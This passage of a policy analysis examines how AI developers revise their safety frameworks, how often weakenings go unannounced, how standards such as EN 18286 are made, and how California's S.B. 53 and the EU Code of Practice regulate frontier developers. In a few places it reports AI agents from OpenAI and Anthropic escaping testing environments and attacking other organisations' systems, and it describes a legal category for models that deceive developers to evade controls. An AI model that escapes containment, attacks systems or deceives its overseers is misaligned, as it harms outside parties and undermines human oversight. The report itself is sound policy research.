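In August 2025 xAI committed in its framework not to deploy any model that lied at least half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and that the company argued the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Critics could dispute that argument because both the limit and the result were public. In June 2026 xAI replaced the limit with a general statement that it would judge whether each risk was acceptable.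 Zhu found no account of that revision, or of any of xAI's three earlier ones.

Weakenings were also harder to spot. On the strict reading, 70% of them were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. The first, which Diane Vaughan developed from the Challenger space shuttle disaster, is that specialists each see only their own part of an organisation's work. Changelog writers might therefore record the changes they meant to make and miss the rest. That would explain gaps, but not why the gaps favour the company. The second is that organisations display formal commitments to outsiders while their conduct drifts away from them, so they have reason to publicise what they add and play down what they loosen. Zhu thinks the second fits better but does not infer intent, since changelog writers may simply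 be more enthusiastic about new measures.

The evidence for this asymmetry is weaker than the evidence for the overall rates. On the lenient reading, the gap almost vanishes, with 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings silent. Developers left out both kinds of change about equally often, but they were more likely to name the subject without giving the direction when they loosened something. The test behind the 70% and 52% figures (p = 0.022) also treats every change as independent, although changes within one revision come from the same authors. The gap appears in seven of the eight pairs, but some of those pairs have very few strengthenings. In Anthropic's version 3.0, the comparison is between 77% of 56 weakenings and 75% of four strengthenings.

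### Redlines, lists, narratives and silence

Developers document their revisions in three ways. A redline is a marked-up copy that shows every insertion and deletion, an itemised account lists individual changes, and a narrative account describes the revision in prose, usually in an announcement. Some revisions come with no account. The rates below come from the five itemised and three narrative revisions that Zhu traced.

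| Form of account | Revisions | Strict rate | Lenient rate | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redline | 5, all Anthropic's | 0% by definition | 0% by definition | Every change of wording, but not which ones matter |
| Itemised list | 6 | 61% | 29% | The changes that the developer chose to list |
| Narrative | 4 | 70% | 32% | The main themes and the reasons for them |
| None | 4, all xAI's | Undefined | Undefined | Nothing, without comparing the two texts |

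The difference between lists and narratives could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Zhu argues that the number of separate items matters more than the form. Across the eight revisions, accounts with more items tended to have lower strict rates (a rank correlation of −0.58), and the correlation with word count was weaker (−0.24). This evidence is thin, because the first correlation shrinks to −0.13 when the number of items is divided by the number of changes each account had to cover. The word counts also look uncertain, since Zhu gives the account of version 3.0 as 14,274 words and Anthropic's post is far shorter.

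To check that redlines should be scored zero, Zhu examined the one for Anthropic's change from version 3.0 to 3.1. It marked all five material changes. A reader who relied only on Anthropic's two prose summaries would have missed two of the five on the strict reading. Anthropic published redlines for five of the eight revisions in Zhu's table, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision. It keeps every version of the policy on its website, so a patient reader can still compare them.

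Outsiders cannot always see how a framework has changed. Anthropic's compliance document has a changelog that describes four versions, but the company had withdrawn the first three from the site that hosted them, so outsiders could not check the descriptions. On nine occasions, developers replaced a framework file without changing its version label. Most of the edits were trivial, such as a corrected spelling, but Meta's replacement of March 2025 narrowed the scope of the whole framework to models that exceeded the most capable existing models, excluding those that only matched them. Two people who downloaded "version 1.1" a month apart could therefore have had documents with different commitments.

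### The proposal to list every change

California requires developers to justify a material modification within thirty days. Under the EU Code of Practice, signatories must give the AI Office a changelog within five business days, explaining how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that both duties require the wrong thing. A developer can justify a revision well without identifying what it revised. For example, Anthropic's post on version 3.0 makes a serious argument about competition and the limits of testing, but a reader would not learn from it that the list of worrying capabilities had been removed.

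Zhu therefore proposes an enumeration duty, which would require a developer to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens that commitment. Readers would have to be able to check the list against the text. The AI Office could also calculate the silent revision rate for every signatory now, because it receives each update.

Early but weak evidence suggests that existing duties have not solved the problem. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and 67% for the five completed afterwards. The revisions are too few, and come from too many different companies, to show much about the law's effect.

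The proposal doesn't quite support Zhu's suggestion that a redline would automatically satisfy the new duty, because the duty includes stating the direction of each change. Anthropic never stated a direction for two of the five changes Zhu traced in the redline. A redline of a complete rewrite would also mark nearly every line, so it would be little help in finding the twenty or thirty changes that matter. In that case, a list of changes with their directions would be more useful, and the redline could be used to check that the list is complete.

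Someone would also have to decide which changes are material. Developers would have an interest in counting few changes as material, so the duty would need a definition at least as precise as Zhu's. Repeated runs of the coding agreed closely on which changes were material and on whether commitments had become stronger or weaker, which suggests that such a definition can be applied consistently.

### How reliable the measurements are

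Only Zhu has coded the changes by hand. A Claude model coded them first, and Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and spot-checked the rest. Claude models also did the three repeat runs, a blind re-coding of disputed rows and a second coding of a sample of fifty. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. There is no sign that using Claude favoured Anthropic, but models from one family may well share misreadings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people.

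Even these coders often disagreed about whether a change had been announced. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The two models that coded the sample scored at least 0.92 against Zhu's codes on materiality and direction, but only 0.59 and 0.60 on announcement, below 0.667, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced, and the strict rate depends on that distinction.

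When Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mainly because Zhu moved 80 changes from silent to partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The finding that developers' accounts leave much of a revision unclear has held up so far, but the share of changes they omit altogether is much less certain. Zhu has released the materials for a human re-coding, which would be the most useful next test.

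Zhu also has no comparison group. Nobody has calculated a silent revision rate for the policies of banks, airlines or software companies, so a strict rate of 64% might be unusually poor or normal for long corporate documents.

A change can be silent in Zhu's sense and still be public knowledge, because only the company's own publications count as its account. That excludes outside analyses, such as GovAI's, and *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a more detailed personal post published on the same day as version 3.0 by Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy. Specialists who follow these sources know more than the rate suggests, but a regulator or journalist who relies on the official account misses this information.

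Other assessments found the same direction of change, though they did not measure how visible it was. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The panel called this "moving the goalposts". The institute campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, so its verdict is not neutral, but Zhu reached a similar result by a quite different method.

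### Watching conduct as well as text

All of these comparisons concern what developers publish. A company may still do something it no longer promises to do, as Anthropic did when it paused releases in November 2026, or abandon a practice that its published framework still includes.

The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, runs a dashboard called Watchtower that logs announced and unannounced edits to AI companies' policies and records apparent violations. The group also rates how well companies have kept their Seoul commitments, as described in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

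In one case Gallagher reports, the text of the framework did not change. Google DeepMind's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that the mode ran on the older model, that the existing evaluations applied, and that Google had done further safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated mode had been running on this new model all along, though Google has not confirmed this in the exchanges she reports.

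This kind of monitoring can catch a breach within days, whereas Zhu's method works only after the next version of a framework is published. But the Watchtower collects cases rather than sampling them, so it cannot show how often developers keep their commitments. It also depends on outsiders noticing that something is wrong and on the company answering their questions.

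## Technical standards and the committees that write them

No company can amend a technical standard by itself, because any change has to go through the committee that wrote it. Standards are therefore more stable than safety frameworks, but they take longer to produce. So far the committees have worked mostly on everyday uses of AI, such as hiring software, and much less on catastrophic risks from frontier models.

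### From proposal to periodic review

SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), writes international AI standards. Its best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, and auditors can certify companies against it. The European committee is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. As Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) explains, CEN and CENELEC are two of the three organisations that the EU officially recognises as makers of European standards.

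The procedures are similar. Someone proposes a project, and the committee's members decide whether to take it up. A working group of experts drafts the standard and revises it until the committee is ready to show it to outsiders. In Europe, according to the law firm CMS, national standards bodies then circulate the draft for public comment and vote on it, a step called the enquiry. The experts deal with the comments, and the national bodies normally hold a formal vote on the final text before publication.

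At ISO and IEC, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Consensus means that no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial point, so it does not require unanimity.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) reports that ISO reviews its standards every five years and IEC every three to twelve. Anthropic went from version 3.0 of its safety framework to version 3.4 in less than five months.

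### Who drafts, who votes and who pays

Experts write the drafts, but only national standards bodies vote. A company, university or trade union that wants to take part joins its national body, such as Germany's DIN, which can appoint the member's experts to the committee. European Commission officials attend JTC 21 as observers. The Commission counted seven of them, five from the AI Office's regulation and compliance unit, in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The observers explain the law and comment on drafts, but they don't write the text or vote.

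Participants generally pay for their own experts' time, which is easier for a large company than for a consumer group. To narrow the gap, the EU funds four organisations that represent consumers (ANEC), trade unions (ETUC), environmental groups (ECOS) and small firms (SBS). This funding totals about €4.2 million a year, based on the Commission's average figures, and covers standards of every kind, not only those for AI.

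Standards bodies also earn money by selling documents. DIN (2026) charged at least €149.80 for the draft of the AI quality management standard while inviting public comments on it. In March 2024 the European Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing harmonised standards despite their copyright (Euronews, 2024). About 3,650 of some 27,000 European standards are harmonised, according to Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*.

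### EN 18286, from request to Official Journal

Since 1985 the EU has often set only essential requirements in product legislation and left the technical detail to standards. The AI Act works this way for high-risk AI systems, which include systems used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Article 17 requires their providers to run a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for how they design, test and monitor what they build. The European standard EN 18286 supplies the detail. (It was called prEN 18286 while it was still a draft.)

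The Commission starts the process with a formal request. When the standard is finished, the Commission assesses it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the law presumes that a provider following the standard complies with the part of the Act that the standard covers.

adamleonsmith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, dates the request to May 2023, over a year before the final AI Act was published, and the approval of the project to October 2024. The Commission had to replace its request in 2025 to match the Act.

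JTC 21 could not simply reuse ISO/IEC 42001 because the Commission rejected it for Article 17. The Commission found that the standard differed fundamentally from the Act in its concept of risk and in the purpose of its management system. ISO's general risk standard, ISO 31000, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so a company can assess risk against its own goals, whereas the AI Act is about harm to other people. EN 18286 reflects this difference. CMS points out that it defines quality in terms of regulatory compliance and the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, not customer satisfaction.

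In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the Act. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. The officials' checklist came from product regulation and did not always suit the task. One criterion was that requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources, which is an awkward test for a standard about how a company organises itself.

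The Commission urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with the delay, and in October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures. These let small drafting groups finish the most delayed standards and let a standard skip the formal vote if it had passed its enquiry. The enquiry on the quality management draft opened on 30 October, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, which at the time listed a publication date of 31 January 2027. CMS gives 27 December 2025 as the closing date, although DIN accepted comments in Germany until 20 April 2026.

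This draft still went to a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July and that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

The process took about 41 months, and 17 of them had passed before JTC 21 had an approved project. The period from the start of the enquiry to citation lasted just under a year. Most of the delay therefore came from starting the work and agreeing on a draft, not from voting. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union postponed the high-risk duties and gave the lateness of this and other standards as a reason.

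CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says "This standard changes everything". The presumption of conformity covers only Article 17 of the Act, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains. The Act also has requirements on risk management, cybersecurity and logging, among others, and until the Commission cites standards on those subjects, providers will have to show compliance in some other way.

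### What the Commission can do instead of waiting

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request for a standard, miss its deadline or deliver inadequate work, and no suitable standard is expected soon. A provider that follows these specifications gets the same legal presumption of compliance as it would by following a harmonised standard. Otherwise, it must show that its own solution is at least as good as the specifications.

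The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans at that stage to adopt common specifications. It preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps fill the gaps with guidance, but it would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment. Common specifications are attractive mainly because they are faster to produce, but officials would have to supply technical knowledge that now comes largely from the companies and other experts on the committee.

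On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a wider reform, which it expects to cut the average time to develop a European standard from six years to four. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, the Commission would set clearer deadlines, clarify when it can use common specifications, and let companies rely on interim results. It could also turn to other standards organisations when a need is urgent or highly specialised. The European Parliament and the Council must still approve the proposal.

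The last of these options could matter for frontier AI, where expertise is concentrated in a few companies. A specialised organisation might produce a standard faster, but possibly because fewer people with different interests took part. The Commission also proposed free access to harmonised standards and stronger duties to include small firms, civil society and academics. Unless those duties also applied to the faster routes, the reform would save time partly by leaving these groups out.

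### The American route

The main American reference document is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, published in January 2023 after public consultation. No federal law requires private companies to follow it. The framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company assigns responsibility, works out where a system could cause harm, measures the risks and decides how to deal with them. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI.

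NIST can amend its AI Risk Management Framework without a vote by national standards bodies, which makes the framework easier to update but more exposed to changes of government. In July 2025 the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from it.

NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI tests models for dangerous capabilities, such as those in cyberattacks and biology, under voluntary agreements with developers. It also works on guidance for such tests. In February 2026 it began an initiative on standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. CAISI's work is more closely related to frontier risk than EN 18286 is, but an American developer that follows its guidance gains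 nothing under federal law comparable to the legal presumption a European provider gains by following EN 18286.

### Safety frameworks compared with risk standards

Ziosi and colleagues, led from the University of Oxford, compared the 2025 safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. They mainly used ISO 31000, its AI counterpart ISO/IEC 23894, and a guide to safety that ISO and IEC use when writing other standards. They also drew on ISO 14971, which covers medical devices.

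| Step | Strength of the standards | Strength of the frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning responsibility | Top management is accountable, and a separate body oversees it | Some provide for incident reports and testing by outsiders |
| Setting limits | Criteria refer to the likelihood and severity of harm | Thresholds describe specific dangerous capabilities |
| Finding risks | A broad search that includes the limits of current knowledge | A ready list of frontier dangers |
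| Analysing risks | Several methods, leading to an estimate of risk | Model tests, with early warning signs that trigger deeper ones |
| Reducing risks | A justified plan and a check on the risk that remains | Specific safeguards, such as misuse filters and staged release |

The two differ most in how they set limits. In aviation, catastrophic failures must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Safety frameworks mostly describe a frightening scenario in words. They rarely give its likelihood or the reason for the threshold, and readers cannot tell whether a "high" level for biology represents as much risk as a "high" level for cyberattacks.

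Ziosi and colleagues want future standards to combine the methods of the older standards with the specific content of the frameworks. This is sensible but may be harder than it sounds. Aviation regulators can use a numerical limit because engineers have long records of how parts fail. Nobody has a comparable record for AI-assisted bioweapons, so a developer that had to give a probability might give a guess that looks precise.

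Adopting a general risk standard would also leave the central decision with the developer. ISO 31000 sets out how an organisation should choose and justify its risk criteria, but the organisation still chooses them. A developer could follow the procedure faithfully and still settle on a dangerous threshold. Outsiders could, however, see its reasons and criticise them.

Several contributors to the comparison work at SaferAI, as Stelling and colleagues do, so the two studies are not independent evidence that frameworks lack rigour. Neither study tested whether companies that follow risk standards have fewer accidents.

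The frameworks have also changed. In October 2025 Ziosi and colleagues credited Anthropic with tying a defined set of safeguards to each of its safety levels. Four months later, Anthropic dropped that practice for future models in version 3.0 of its framework. A committee that had started to write a standard based on the practice would have lost its leading example before finishing a first draft.

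### Is there a standard for frontier AI?

No recognised standards body appears to have published a standard for frontier AI risk yet, and in October 2025 Ziosi and colleagues still wrote of such standards as something for the future. The Commission's request to JTC 21 covers high-risk systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use, whereas a frontier model is dangerous because of what it can do in almost any use. The EU relies for now on its Code of Practice for the most capable general-purpose models.

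The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, is doing some of the groundwork. It published a brief on the components of safety frameworks in November 2024 and began a series of technical reports on them in April 2025. The forum is not a recognised standards body, and its papers do not go through a public enquiry or a vote by national bodies, but they can shape a later standard by settling the vocabulary and the list of steps. Ziosi and colleagues relied on the forum's publications to explain what a safety framework is.

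Standards committees often start from existing industry practice, and doing so is not improper. A standard for frontier AI would therefore probably begin as a description of what developers already do. Whether it became stricter would depend on who sat on the committee and whether they knew enough to challenge the draft.

### Legitimacy and the cost of taking part

Supporters of consensus standards argue that the procedure gives the standards an authority that a company policy lacks. Anyone affected can join through a national body or comment during the enquiry, and the committee has to deal with serious objections. In Europe, the Commission can also refuse to cite a standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to it after citation.

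Critics reply that the right to take part is of little use to people who lack the money and specialised knowledge needed to attend working groups for several years. The Commission acknowledges that the four organisations it funds struggle with the length of the process, the costs and a lack of skills. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting.

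The figures on industry's share conflict. In a January 2025 study, Corporate Europe Observatory counted a little over half of JTC 21's members as coming from companies or consultancies. The Commission has no official statistics, but it cites an internal questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. Consultants may explain part of the gap, since they could be counted as business in the first tally and as independent in the second. Outsiders cannot check, because the questionnaire results are on a members-only platform and the committee's code of conduct bars participants from revealing one another's affiliations without consent.

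Counting experts would not settle the charge of domination anyway, since one well-prepared expert can influence a draft more than five who rarely attend. The drafting of EN 18286 is some evidence against the charge. SBS, which represents small firms, led the working group that wrote it. ANEC, a consumer group, contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But small AI companies also have an interest in light requirements, and ANEC's participation does not show that it got what it asked for.

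The Commission argues that industry has to play a central role because it has the technical expertise and will use the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory proposed applying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, under which members declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission rejected the proposal because those rules would exclude the companies that build AI systems. This is a good argument against excluding companies, but a weak one against making experts disclose whom they work for, because disclosure would not remove anyone from the committee.

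The Commission holds that a draft is not part of EU law until the Official Journal cites it, and that the court's 2024 ruling therefore does not give the public a right to the drafts or minutes. This means the right applies only once the text is final. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness in how these organisations develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The most useful documents would be the working drafts and comments, which could show whose proposals ended up in the final text.

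## How laws take up developers' own norms

No recognised standard covers frontier AI risk yet, so lawmakers have had to start from developers' own frameworks. They can do this in four ways. A statute can require each developer to publish its own framework and follow it. A regulator can organise the drafting of a common code and accept adherence to it as evidence of compliance with the law. A state can approve outside verifiers to check what developers do. Or it can set baseline standards that every developer must meet, regardless of its own framework.

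| Technique | Case | Who writes the safety standard | Who can lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish and follow a framework | California's S.B. 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer | The developer, if it publishes and justifies the change |
| Negotiated code | EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Independent experts write the code, and each developer writes a framework to fit it | A new drafting round for the code; the developer for its framework, within the code's limits |
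| Approved verifiers | California's S.B. 813 and A.B. 1405, signed in 2026 | A state commission, for auditors to apply | The commission |
| State baseline | California's recommendations of November 2026, a proposal only | The state | The state |

### California's S.B. 53, step by step

The California Legislature found in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that some did not report consistently or fully enough. The Act therefore makes the practice compulsory. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability that the public can monitor and enforce.

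The Act applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those using more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large frontier developer must write a framework, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. The Act does not require any particular approach, so a developer could presumably write that it rarely uses outside assessors. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that the law lets the company choose its own standards and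 methods, then requires the company to follow them.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification.

A developer that releases a new or substantially modified model must also publish a report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. A system card, the technical document that developers already publish with a new model, is enough if it contains this information. For models used inside the company, a large developer must send non-public summaries of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes.

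All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require actual harm:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
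- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face in July 2026 caused no reported deaths or injuries, so OpenAI probably had to report it only if it fitted this category.

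Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the Act. A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance, or failing to follow its own framework. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just counts as large. The share is much smaller for the biggest developers, so the publicity of a lawsuit may matter more to them than the fine.

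Staff who work on these risks also have legal protection if they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a violation or a serious danger. Large developers must give these staff an anonymous way to report internally and update them monthly on the company's response.

### When a developer weakens its framework

Suppose a framework contains the sentence "We will not release a model above this threshold without this safeguard." If the developer releases such a model without the safeguard, it has failed to comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty. But if it first changes "will not" to "may decide not to" and then releases the same model, it has complied. The developer must publish a material change with a justification, but no official has to approve the change, and the Act sets no standard for the justification.

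S.B. 53 makes a developer's promise enforceable only while it remains in the developer's published safety framework. The law may also discourage firm promises, because a company can avoid legal risk by writing "may" instead of "will."

The Act puts some limits on this route. The framework must still address all ten subjects, so a developer cannot delete its section on thresholds. The justification must not be materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk, although the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer also probably cannot cure an earlier breach by changing the text afterwards, since the penalty is for failing to comply with the framework it had at the time.

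Two gaps in the drafting make the duty harder to enforce. The Act does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes. It also does not specify when a modification takes effect. A developer might adopt a looser text, release a model under it the next day and publish the change four weeks later. A court would have to decide whether the old version, still on the website, bound the company in the meantime.

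xAI dropped its numerical limit on dishonest answers in June 2026, apparently without explanation, which illustrates the difference between changing a rule and failing to explain the change. If the revised document is xAI's framework for the purposes of S.B. 53, and the change was material, then publishing no justification within 30 days would be a violation. Dropping the limit would not.

Some well-known promises may never become enforceable in this way. If Anthropic's separate compliance document is the framework that the Act refers to, the duty to comply probably does not cover promises that appear only in its Responsible Scaling Policy. A false statement about managing catastrophic risk would still be unlawful wherever Anthropic made it.

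Following a framework does not protect a developer from other laws, because S.B. 53 adds to existing duties without replacing any. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office alleges that the company created a public nuisance by testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards, in violation of the state's law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he is seeking $2,500 per violation and an order requiring OpenAI to monitor its systems and secure its testing environments.

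These are only allegations so far. A court that applies a general law on unfair practices can consider whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, whereas the duty to comply under S.B. 53 requires only that they match OpenAI's own text. OpenAI cannot amend the general law, but that law gives developers little advance notice of what they have to do.

### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows the same design but differs mostly in reporting and enforcement. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and the Act lacks whistleblower protections, according to CSIS. New York also gives oversight to a new office in its Department of Financial Services and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

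A more important difference is that Illinois's S.B. 315 requires outside evaluation. California requires large developers only to disclose how far they involved outsiders, and New York adopted the same rule. In Illinois, a developer still writes the framework but can no longer be the only judge of its own safety work.

### The argument for "trust but verify"

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing S.B. 1047, set out the reasoning behind S.B. 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how California should carry out the law, develops that reasoning.

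Some argue that governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes so quickly. A government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Developers hold much of the technical knowledge needed to write good rules. Proponents of this view therefore say the state should trust developers to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and should empower public bodies to verify developers' claims. The evidence can later support better rules.

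Much depends on how California applies S.B. 53. Singer and colleagues point to choices such as which companies it should cover, how detailed a framework has to be, and how officials should sort incident reports. They think California also needs to go beyond the Act, with stronger outside evaluation, better information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate its own development.

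So far California has relied more on trusting developers than on verifying their compliance. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, the July 2025 version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits to test whether developers followed their own protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Lawmakers removed the requirement before passing the bill. A later analysis for the California Legislature lists other late amendments that reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, excluded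 contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made the assessments of internal use confidential.

The main objection is that the regulated party still chooses the standard, and better verification would not change that. A perfect audit under S.B. 53 would show only that a developer had followed its own framework. Two developers could both pass while taking very different risks, and the one with the vaguer framework would pass more easily.

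Supporters can reply that the choice is temporary. Once every developer has to publish its framework, outsiders can compare the frameworks, identify the weakest, and give the legislature evidence for a stricter law. The plan is reasonable if the evidence comes in and lawmakers act on it.

California has begun to act, but mostly because of other evidence. On 18 September 2026, less than a year after signing S.B. 53, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes the order to growing public alarm and to incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their testing environments and attacked other organisations' systems. Those incidents became public largely because the companies and their victims disclosed them, and the Act's high reporting threshold would have excluded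 many of them. Newsom asked for proposals to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The first official, anonymised summary of incident reports under S.B. 53 is not due until January 2027.

*Trust but Verify* discloses that some of its contributors have since changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped to lead the working group behind the 2025 report, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, one of the study's advisers, is at OpenAI, and Michael Chen is at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. They did the work before they moved, and the argument has to be judged on its merits, but these job changes show how few people specialise in this subject and how easily they move between regulators, researchers and developers.

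### The EU's negotiated code

The EU gives developers less freedom over the content of their safety norms. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Code of Practice explains how they can do it.

The drafting took about nine months. The independent experts convened by the AI Office published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025 (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #26*, 2025). The nearly 1,000 participants (Hill, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025) included model providers, companies that build products on the models, academics and civil society groups. The European Parliament's research service counts 40 measures in the final code (EPRS, *EU AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

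The measures fall into three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters concern every provider of a general-purpose model, while the safety and security chapter concerns only providers whose models pose systemic risk.

The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 signatories in February 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Companies may sign individual chapters. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

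A company that signs the code of practice gains a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. This is weaker than the legal presumption that comes with a harmonised standard. It is also temporary, because the code is meant to fill the gap until European standards exist. Those are expected in August 2027 or later, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. A company that does not sign has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission can also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine, which may reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

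Each signatory still writes its own safety framework, but the code restricts what the framework can contain. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which METR (2025) interprets as one that meets and exceeds best practice. METR has written a template that marks which clauses come from the code, which from S.B. 53 and which from neither, so a company can cover both in one document.

The framework also has to specify who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's October 2026 report on interpreting this part of the code, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, lists four responsibilities that a provider must allocate: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. Management must also give whoever holds these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. These requirements address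 the unclear lines of authority that Stelling and colleagues found in most of the 2025 frameworks.

A signatory that updates its framework has five business days to give the AI Office the full new version, with a changelog that explains how and why the text changed. The public may get only a summary, and only where publishing one helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. California allows 30 days but requires developers to publish the new framework itself, with redactions allowed for reasons such as trade secrets or security. Neither system requires developers to get approval before making a change.

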